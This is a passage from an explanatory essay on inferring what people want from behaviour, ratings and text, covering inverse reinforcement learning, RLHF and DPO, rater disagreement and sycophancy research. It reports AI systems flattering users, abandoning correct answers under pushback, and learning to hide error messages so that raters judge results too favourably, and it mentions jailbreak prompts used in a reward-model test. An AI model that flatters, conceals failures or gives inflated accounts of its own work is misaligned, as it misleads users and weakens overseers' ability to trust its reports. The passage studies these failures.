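Researchers who want to infer preferences from behaviour therefore have to supply assumptions about planners, and some have tried to make them more realistic than noisy rationality. Evans and colleagues, who wrote about the smoker and the donut shop, did this for temptation. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount future rewards by a constant factor per step. Psychologists have found that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $r$ that is $d$ minutes away is worth

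$$\frac{r}{1 + kd}$$

where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose that $k$ is 1, that a donut is worth 10 and is four minutes' walk away, and that a vegetarian lunch is worth 15 and is six minutes away. At the outset the donut is worth 10/5 = 2 and the lunch 15/7, or about 2.1, so the walker sets off for lunch. At the donut shop's door, the donut is worth 10 and the lunch, still two minutes away, is worth 5. She goes in.

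A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal, because each minute of walking raises the value of both meals by the same proportion. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor has to treat part of the walk as a random slip. If she gives in every week, random slips become implausible, and he will probably conclude that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues instead inferred a person's preferences together with how she discounts and what she falsely believes, so their model can treat the donut as a lapse.

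In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and compared an observer who knew the kind with one who assumed noisy rationality. Assuming the wrong kind worsened the observer's inferences far more than any difference between the kinds did. In one grid, a walker who looked at most four steps ahead headed for a nearby reward because a better one was too far away for him to notice. An observer who assumed noisy rationality concluded that the far reward couldn't be much better than the near one. An observer who knew the bias could sometimes infer more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, because perfectly rational people with quite different preferences often act alike.

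Mistakes about a person's options can be even worse than mistakes about her reasoning. Suppose the colleague takes fruit because the cake has run out by the time she reaches the table. An observer who thinks there was cake left will infer that she dislikes it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) found that, in the most extreme case, a robot's inference shifts strongly towards the opposite of the true reward, because the robot thinks the person picked the worst thing available.

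Writing down every bias by hand is slow, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner from data. Because the theorem still applies, their method needs either some tasks where the person's reward is already known, from which a network can learn how she plans, or the assumption that her planner is close to noisily rational. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, report that Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

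### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Nobody will ever write down a perfect model of how people act. That would be tolerable if small errors in the model led to only small errors in the inferred preferences, but researchers disagree about whether this is true.

Hong and colleagues show that, for tasks with continuous actions such as steering, a model can be as close as one likes to how a person really behaves and still lead to a badly wrong reward function. But they had to contrive this case by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the observer's data. They also prove that the error in the inferred reward is, on average, at most proportional to the error in the model if two conditions hold. The data must single out one best-fitting reward, and behaviour must be strongly log-concave in the rewards. The second condition means, roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding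 should never push someone who already prefers it towards vanilla. They admit that even simple navigation problems can violate this condition.

Hong and colleagues also tested ten volunteers, who played a computer game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate this play, then shifted the observer's assumptions step by step from expert play towards the network's. The closer the assumptions came to the network's play, the more accurately the observer inferred where the players were trying to land. This is encouraging, but the players' aim of landing on the pad was built into the observer, and the only unknown was one number, the pad's position.

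In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) looked for guarantees that hold for any reward function. They found that an observer who assumes noisy rationality can be wrong about the rationality parameter and still rank every policy correctly, provided that the parameter is positive. In the table above, for example, cake ranks above fruit whether $\beta$ is 1 or 2. If the observer only needs to know which behaviour would be best for the person, it is enough that the person takes the best action more often than any other, however they choose. A walker who usually gives in at the donut shop fails even this weaker condition.

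Even a small error about how much a person discounts the future can lead an observer to infer very different preferences from the ones she has. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. If the observer assumes a discount factor that is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred and actual reward functions can be as large as 0.5, which means that they are almost unrelated.

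Reward shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor $\gamma_1$ while the person's is $\gamma_2$. He can't tell her real reward function from one with an added bonus for progress of $\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move. If his factor were right the bonus would cancel over a long path, but at hers each move leaves a remainder of

$$(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$$

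With factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and values of $\Phi$ up to 1,000, the remainder can reach 10 per move. If her real rewards are around 1, the remainder can be about ten times as large.

A sensible algorithm might never propose such enormous bonuses. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible reward functions may avoid the problem, but the designer then has to make sure that the person's real one is still in the set. They also criticise the more hopeful result from Hong and colleagues, who compare rewards number by number, so that valuing cake at +0.01 counts as nearly the same as valuing it at −0.01, although the rankings are opposite. Skalse and Abate add that the result requires the data to single out one reward, which fails in most real cases.

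The two pairs of claims are compatible. Improving the model of behaviour helps when someone has already narrowed down what a person might want, as in the landing game, but guarantees little when the person might want anything. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer treatment of the same questions, concludes that ambiguity and modelling error will never entirely disappear, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

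### Treating engagement as preference

Social media companies infer millions of people's preferences from their behaviour. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for at least two minutes. This amounts to assuming that people engage with what they want to see, but a person may also linger on a post because it appals her.

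Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this assumption in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). As their 2023 preprint describes, they recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order, rated the emotions in each post and said whether they wanted to see posts like it. Because both sets reflected whom people had chosen to follow, the comparison isolated what the algorithm added.

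Posts picked by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than those in a chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed, so their behaviour suggests that they prefer it. But when asked, readers did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked.

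Answering a survey is also behaviour, so the survey did not necessarily show what people really want. Someone may enjoy angry posts and be embarrassed to say so, or may sincerely disapprove of them and be unable to look away, and the data fit both explanations. Milli and colleagues reasonably describe survey answers as more reflective, but trusting those answers over people's clicks is a normative assumption. It also has drawbacks. When the researchers built a feed from posts that people said they valued, it contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader's own views.

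In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter. They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values that people say they hold.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Donald Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) examines a similar problem in the philosophy of language, that of understanding a speaker whose language is completely unknown. If the speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining. But this follows only if he believes that it is raining, and the interpreter can't find out what he believes without understanding what he says. Beliefs and meanings, like wants and planners, are two unknowns that have to be inferred from the same evidence. Davidson's solution was a principle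 of charity, which tells the interpreter to assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards.

David Lewis included desires in a 1974 paper also called *Radical Interpretation*. He supposed that the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked what would determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. One of his constraints is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is that they should be the ones we would expect of someone with his history who shared our basic values and ways of learning from evidence. These constraints rule out the planner that always picks the worst option. Lewis also had an answer to proofs like the one Armstrong and Mindermann later gave. He thought that if someone showed that all the known constraints allow two perfect solutions, this would prove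 only that some constraint is still missing.

Richard Grandy, in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), thought that the principle of charity could lead an interpreter to count people as right too often. Paul arrives at a party and remarks that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man he sees is not a philosopher and has water in his martini glass. The only person actually drinking a martini is a philosopher in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Under the principle of charity, Paul would be talking about the man in the garden, since that makes his remark true. Grandy thought it obvious that Paul has made an understandable mistake about the man in front of him. Under Grandy's "principle of humanity", an interpreter assumes that other people's beliefs and desires are related to each other and to the world in much the same way as the interpreter's own.

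An interpreter who assumes that the dieting colleague acts as rationally as possible will conclude that she wanted the cake and that her resolution meant little. One who has broken resolutions himself will recognise a lapse. The principle of humanity therefore gives a better planner than the assumption of rationality does, but it relies on the interpreter being similar to her. An AI system that took its own workings as the model of an ordinary person would badly misjudge hunger. It could follow Grandy's advice only by modelling people on a good description of how human wants, beliefs and actions fit together.

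### Where the assumptions could come from

People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so they conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation.

This seems right if "observation" means watching what others do. But people also know something about their own wants through introspection. Someone who has longed for cake and refused it knows that she can want something without choosing it. If she assumes that others are like her, she can apply much of what she knows about herself to them. Behaviour can't prove that assumption, but making it replaces hundreds of separate assumptions about particular biases.

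People also tell each other what they want and which of their actions they regret. The theorem applies to speech too, since speech is a kind of behaviour and a planner who always acted against his own preferences would also misstate them. An observer who assumes that people usually mean what they say can learn a lot from their remarks, but can't get that assumption from the remarks alone.

Agreement also does not show that people are right, or that they share very much. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves emphasise how much judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and even within one person from day to day. The shared part may be little more than the expectation that people tend to pursue what they want and avoid pain, with the rest varying by upbringing.

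The mathematics does not require these assumptions to come from a body or a childhood. A programmer can supply one by specifying that $\beta$ is greater than zero, which settles whether the colleague likes cake. Evans and colleagues supplied another when they gave their model a formula for temptation. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, want designers to write down ethical principles as well, because no description of what people do implies what anyone ought to do. Their example is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They point out that it would have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street. An explicit principle could prevent that, but it would not specify where the passenger wants to go.

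It is unclear whether anyone could write down enough assumptions to infer preferences from behaviour. A designer might specify that regret is a sign of a mistake. That is correct for the dieting colleague, but wrong for someone who enjoyed her cake and felt bad only because her mother remarked on it. Most people would easily recognise exceptions like this but struggle to list them in advance. To handle them, a designer would have to keep asking people, or find a way for the system to use what people have already written about regret.

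## Learning from ratings and comparisons

Another way to find out what people want is to ask them. Developers of language models usually do this by showing someone two answers to the same request and asking which is better. Choosing takes less effort than writing a good answer. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots from such comparisons in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), and Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to turn a network that continues text into an assistant.

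### Turning comparisons into scores

Nobody can compare every possible answer, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. It takes in a request and an answer and returns a number. Learning from comparisons requires an assumption about how these numbers relate to people's choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

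Here $r(A)$ is the score of answer A, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person picks A over B. This is noisy rationality with two options and $\beta$ fixed at 1. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If they differ by 1, it predicts that people pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, as with the cake and the fruit, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability of the choices people made.

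Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate a result by Skalse and colleagues. If a person chooses exactly as the formula predicts and can see everything she cares about, then with enough comparisons an observer could work out how much she values every course of events, except for a constant added to all the values. This is possible because how often she picks A over B gives the difference between how much she values each. But the result still assumes that she tends to pick the answer she likes better, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that her choices alone can't confirm this.

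### Training on the scores

The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is a request, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started as. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they drift apart. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those that people compared. Without it, training can find strange answers that score highly and that nobody would like.

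The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and their scores differ by 1. The trained model gives the higher-scoring one about seven times as often as the other when $\lambda = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\lambda = 0.1$.

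Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this equation also works in reverse. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) they used it to remove the separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, rearranging the solution expresses an answer's reward in terms of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels $Z(x)$, since it is the same for both answers to a request. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss to minimise is

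$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In effect, training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the starting model acts as an anchor. This is simpler and often more stable than RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well the result generalises to unfamiliar requests compared with an explicit reward model. The assumption about people is exactly the same, so direct preference optimisation does nothing about raters who are biased or badly informed.

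### What laboratories do now

Large laboratories now use more than people's comparisons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's Model Spec, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

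Some of the judges are AI models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI judgements. Developers also give a grading model a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the side effects of the drug", and reward answers that meet them. Anthropic also uses its written constitution in training. Companies publish few details of how they combine these methods, so it is hard to tell how much of a 2026 model's behaviour comes from human ratings. An AI judge still needs some basis for its verdicts, and a rubric contains its author's view of what people want.

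### Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections as choices

Someone who rates a robot's work may also demonstrate the task, push its arm aside or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices. To interpret one, the robot needs the set $C$ of options the person was choosing from, and a function $\psi$ that translates each option into something the robot could do. Noisy rationality then gives the probability that she chooses option $c$:

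$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

| What she does | What she was choosing from | How the robot translates her choice |
|---|---|---|
| compares two paths | those two paths | the path she picked |
| demonstrates a path | every path she could have shown | the path she showed |
| pushes the robot's arm | every push she could have given | its planned path, smoothly bent to fit the push |
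| switches it off | switching it off or leaving it on | stopping there, which she preferred to the rest of its plan |

All four probabilities depend on the same reward function, so the robot can combine the evidence with Bayes' rule.

The set of options also affects how much a choice reveals. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, only one of which crosses the rug, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal. If she instead demonstrates a path around the rug to the goal, the robot learns about both, because she has also rejected every path that doesn't reach the goal.

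However, the robot has to guess which options she considered when she gave the demonstration, whereas in a comparison it knows them. A wrong guess can be harmful, as Freedman and colleagues found for choice sets in general. For example, under the off-switch argument, leaving the robot on counts as mild approval of its plan, but she may have left it on because she was in another room.

Sometimes most of the difficulty lies in translating feedback into the behaviour it describes. Jeon and colleagues include language as a form of feedback, so "do not go over the water" stands for the set of paths that avoid the water. That translation is easy to write down, but a function that did the same for "make it nice for Grandma" would have to contain most of what it takes to understand the person asking.

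### When raters disagree

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a single set of scores. Suppose that many people compare answers A and B. Of these, 60% always pick A, and getting A rather than B benefits each of them by 1 unit. The other 40% always pick B, which benefits each of them by 5 units. The learned scores will differ by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

in favour of A. The average benefit of A is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and that of B is 0.4 × 5 = 2, so on average people would be better off with B by 1.4 units. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because the comparisons record which answer each person prefers and not by how much.

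Training on the scores makes this worse. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds of A in the trained model are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. Users get A about 98% of the time, even though two in five raters wanted B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use a similar example about a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of the students who rate it are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which slightly improves the answers for most students and seriously harms the few who need the money. They call the missing information, here family income, "hidden context", which means anything that affects a rating but that the reward model doesn't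 receive. Hidden context might also include the country a rater grew up in, her mood, or the instructions she was given.

"Distributional Preference Learning" proves that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the learned scores put answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, this ranking usually agrees with average benefit. But the two can disagree even when the majority favours the more beneficial answer in every pair. No other algorithm can always avoid this problem, because very different average benefits can produce identical comparisons. The Borda count also rewards tactical voting, so raters who understand the system may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

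It is less clear that average benefit is the right standard. The example works only if one person's 5 units are comparable with another person's 1, and the ratings don't show that they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Pell Grant case is persuasive because we know from outside the ratings what college costs and what it means to a poor family.

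Their remedy is a reward model that returns a range of possible scores for each answer, wide where raters seem to disagree. They tested it on data that Anthropic had collected by asking some raters which answer was more helpful and others which was more harmless. They also used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. One version of the new model did slightly worse, at 32%, when they used its average scores. With a score near the bottom of each range instead, its rate fell to 13%, and it was no worse at judging helpfulness. This is a good reason to be cautious where people disagree, but caution would not necessarily help the student who needs a grant, because an answer that most raters dislike and a few badly need also has a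 low score near the bottom of its range.

### Flattery

Ratings also reflect whether an answer pleases its reader. Researchers call an AI model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways "sycophancy". Sharma and colleagues tested five older assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised poems and arguments more when users said they liked or had written them. When users questioned a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

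To find out whether ratings encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's rating data using 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was. They used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

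They also wrote prompts in which users stated 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a sensible preference for answers that include an explanation. Corrections with explanations usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

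Human raters similarly tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Because they did not hold the misconceptions themselves and were not allowed to look anything up, their mistakes seem to come more from persuasion than from flattery. A reward model cannot distinguish the two, since it learns only which answer the raters picked.

OpenAI saw the effects on a large scale in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which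 can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, a few expert testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users who tried it, who seemed to like it.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That seems sensible, but it is also a normative assumption, like the one Milli and colleagues made when they treated survey answers as more reflective than clicks. A thumbs-up is sincere evidence that a user liked an answer, and someone has to decide that her opinion next month counts for more.

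More recent measurements suggest that sycophancy has several causes. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. Dropping an answer when the user objected was largely absent from models that had only learned to continue text, but present in every model with further training. When the objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes learning from example answers as well as from comparisons, so these results don't show that ratings alone are responsible. Sharma and colleagues had also found some sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

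Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure in *Gotta Catch them all*. A classifier given only the models' answers identified the correct kind 57.8% of the time, but the models' internal activity separated the three kinds perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. A rater who sees only the answers would therefore struggle to penalise one kind without penalising the others.

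It is also not obvious which answers count as sycophantic. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy and finds that they do not study whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Someone who shows a friend her first poem may want encouragement more than a critique, and a friend who notices this has understood her correctly.

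### Outcomes that raters cannot see

Even an honest rater who is hard to flatter can reward the wrong behaviour, because she can only judge what she sees. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that installs software and gives the user a log of what it did. The system can add a short command that hides error messages.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and no attempt is worth 0. If she sees an error message, she values what happened at −5. If the log contains nothing about the installation, she may think there is a 10% chance that it failed and the system hid the error, and a 90% chance that the system never tried. She then values what happened at −0.5. Hiding the error raises her valuation by 4.5, so training will reinforce it even though she is no better off. The gain would be smaller with a more suspicious user.

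Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", though the system need not intend to deceive. The opposite failure, "overjustification", occurs when a system spends effort proving that it did well. If the user tends to assume that a silent log means no work, the system learns to produce pages of detail that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's. They prove that, under their assumptions, if the behaviour that looks best to raters is not the best for them, it involves at least one of these failures. The proof extends to direct preference optimisation.

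A designer who knew exactly what raters believe when they see a given log could correct for those beliefs. In simulations, this correction produced the best behaviour in three out of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. The correction can still fail when outcomes that matter differently to the user look the same to her. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system was set to hide errors, so her ratings show only an average of how much she values the two outcomes. Identical logs don't always cause this problem. In the example where a silent log could mean either success or no work, her ratings and beliefs together are enough to work out what she values.

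### Whether preferences are the right target

Better raters and fuller logs would make ratings a better measure of what people prefer, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences would still be the wrong target.

One of their reasons is that people can't always rank their options. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not find them equally good. If she did find them equally good, adding a hundred dollars to one should make her prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. A reward model has to give each option a number, so it can represent a preference or a tie, but not a person's inability to rank two options.

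Preferences also change, and AI systems can change them. Suppose the dieting colleague rates her food-ordering assistant every day. The assistant could earn better ratings by finding meals she likes that suit her diet, or by gradually talking her out of the diet. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that we can't tell whether a system respects people's agency or shapes what they come to want by checking whether it satisfies their expressed preferences.

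Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that most of the ratings used in RLHF aren't the raters' own preferences. A rater who says which answer follows the instructions better is applying a criterion, like a judge at a dog show, and may not want either answer herself. They therefore propose that developers aim for the standards appropriate to an AI system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards.

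The best reply is that a defender of learning from preferences can treat what someone prefers today as evidence, and aim at what she would prefer if she were better informed and had thought about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this handles changes in preference that come from learning. They also accept that numerical rewards suit narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. Even if the target were the standards of a good assistant, developers would still ask people to judge examples in order to define those standards. The assistant would also still have to learn what each user prefers, because a good assistant takes this into account.

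This reply justifies most of what developers do with ratings, but it works less well for the colleague's diet. If she gives up the diet because she has learned that it was doing her no good, her informed preference explains why the change was an improvement. However, she might also give it up because the assistant mentioned pastries every afternoon until she stopped caring. She would then sincerely rate the assistant highly, even though she would have been appalled at the time she made the resolution. Deciding which of these judgments to follow requires a standard that neither her earlier nor her later ratings contain.

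## Learning what people want from text and conversation

Diaries, novels, advice columns and online forums contain many stories of people being talked out of their resolutions, and the writer usually makes clear whether the person came to her senses or just gave up. The colleague's ratings of her food-ordering assistant did not include this judgement. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of such writing, so the models may have learned some of the assumptions that behaviour and ratings do not settle.

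### How predicting words could teach a model about wants

Before any training on ratings, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). The training penalty for each word $w_t$ is

$$-\ln P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Suppose a story runs "She had sworn off sugar until Easter. When the cake came round she took a slice, and all the way home she felt", and the next word is "guilty". A model that gave this word a probability of 40% gets a penalty of 0.9, and one that gave it 1% gets 4.6. Over millions of stories, it would be hard to keep the penalty low without learning, in some form, that people tend to regret breaking resolutions, and that a guest who had made no resolution would probably feel something else.

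Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could not tell which parts of a person's behaviour came from her wants and which from her planner. Writers often make this division. Someone who writes "I only took it to be polite" is describing what she wanted, while someone who writes "I don't know what came over me" is blaming her planner. Someone who regrets an evening ranks it below another evening she could have had. An advice columnist who tells a reader that he doesn't miss his ex-wife, he is just lonely, is correcting a man's account of his own wants. Text also contains many of the exceptions that a designer would struggle to list. In many novels, for example, a grown woman enjoys her cake and feels bad only because of what her mother says.

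The no-free-lunch theorem applies to both writing and speech. So a model can learn from text which behaviour people usually treat as showing what someone wants and which they treat as a mistake, but not whether they are right. The advantage of text is that nobody has to list the necessary assumptions.

A model that can reproduce these judgements about what people want will not necessarily rely on the right ones when it helps someone. The same training teaches it to predict a seducer's view of what his victim really wants, and a biscuit company's view that everyone deserves a biscuit in the afternoon. Something else, such as further training or what the user tells it, has to determine which judgements it uses.

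### What people leave out of their writing

Writers tend to write about things that went wrong. Few people record being offered cake and easily turning it down. A model whose only data on dieting came from memoirs would predict that nearly every refusal involves a struggle. In the party calculation, a model trained on text might list the right motives but give them the wrong percentages.

A fairly small number of people also write most of what is publicly available, and they are not a random sample of humanity. This is hard to correct for, even deliberately. The PRISM project recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries to rate AI models' answers, but Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *PRISM-X* that the sample still skews towards white, Western and English-speaking people. A model that learned from such sources may be much better at inferring what some groups want than what others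 do.

People also leave out what they expect the reader to know. Customers ordering a cake, for example, don't usually say that it should arrive the right way up. A model can infer some of these expectations from complaints, since a review complaining about cold soup is good evidence that diners want it hot. But an expectation that is always met may leave no trace in writing. Whether a system that has never been hungry can understand the word "hungry" is a separate problem from missing text.

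### Whether alignment needs language

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that two parties cannot robustly align their values without language, so language is more than a convenient source of evidence.

LaCroix starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, which can arise whenever one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). A customer who orders groceries online wants fresh ones, while the grocer wants to get rid of whatever is about to expire. If the customer could see everything the grocer did, she could write a contract that made him choose the fresh ones, and their conflicting aims would do no harm. Even if the grocer shared her aims, he could still bring the wrong things if he didn't know what she needed. LaCroix concludes that such problems come mainly from missing information. Aligning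 an AI system with its user has the same structure, with the system in the grocer's place.

LaCroix argues that complex alignment requires language. More complex values need a richer channel to convey them, and LaCroix thinks that only human language is rich enough, because its compositionality lets speakers build an unlimited number of new messages from a limited vocabulary.

The contract controls the grocer only if the customer can penalise him for breaking it, and LaCroix accepts that contracts need adequate incentives. A con artist knows what his victim wants and cheats him anyway. So the argument applies to finding out what people want, not to whether a system that knows will act on it. Even if language is the best channel we have, it doesn't follow that no other would work. LaCroix considers a device that reads values directly from the brain, and replies that thought may itself take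 place in a kind of language, but that is a disputed hypothesis. He describes his arguments as plausible, not definitive.

An obvious objection is that inverse reinforcement learning infers values from behaviour without using language. LaCroix replies that behaviour is ambiguous, that the method falsely assumes people choose optimally, and that in high-stakes cases there is no time to wait for enough examples. The last point seems the strongest. A guest can tell her host "I'm allergic to nuts", whereas it could be dangerous for him to find out by watching her eat. The ambiguity of behaviour is a weaker reason to prefer language, because words need interpreting too.

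LaCroix also cites research showing that children's language and their ability to understand other minds develop together and support each other. This is good evidence about how humans acquire these abilities, but it can't rule out other ways of acquiring them.

He denied in 2022 that large language models have language in the relevant sense. He wrote that they capture form without meaning and that human readers project understanding onto their output. But his main argument depends on the transfer of information in new combinations of words, and a system can do that without meeting his stricter requirement. If a shopper writes "anything but the bananas you sent on Tuesday" and the right fruit arrives, the words have conveyed the information. Researchers can therefore measure how much words improve a system's guesses about what someone wants.

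### Words together with actions

A woman puts three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many, but the plates suggest she wants three of each. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a helper that infers what a person wants from both their words and their actions.

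CLIPS models the person as someone who has a goal $g$ and makes a plan $\pi$ for herself and the helper together. She follows her part of the plan with noisy rationality, and sometimes mentions a few of its more important steps. A language model estimates how likely she would be to use particular words, such as "Can you unlock the door for me?", to describe those steps. Leaving out how the world responds to each move, Bayes' rule gives

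$$P(g, \pi \mid a, u) \propto P(g)\, P(\pi \mid g) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, \pi)\, P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

where $a_t$ is what she does at step $t$, $u_t$ is what she says, if anything, and $s_t$ is the state of the room.

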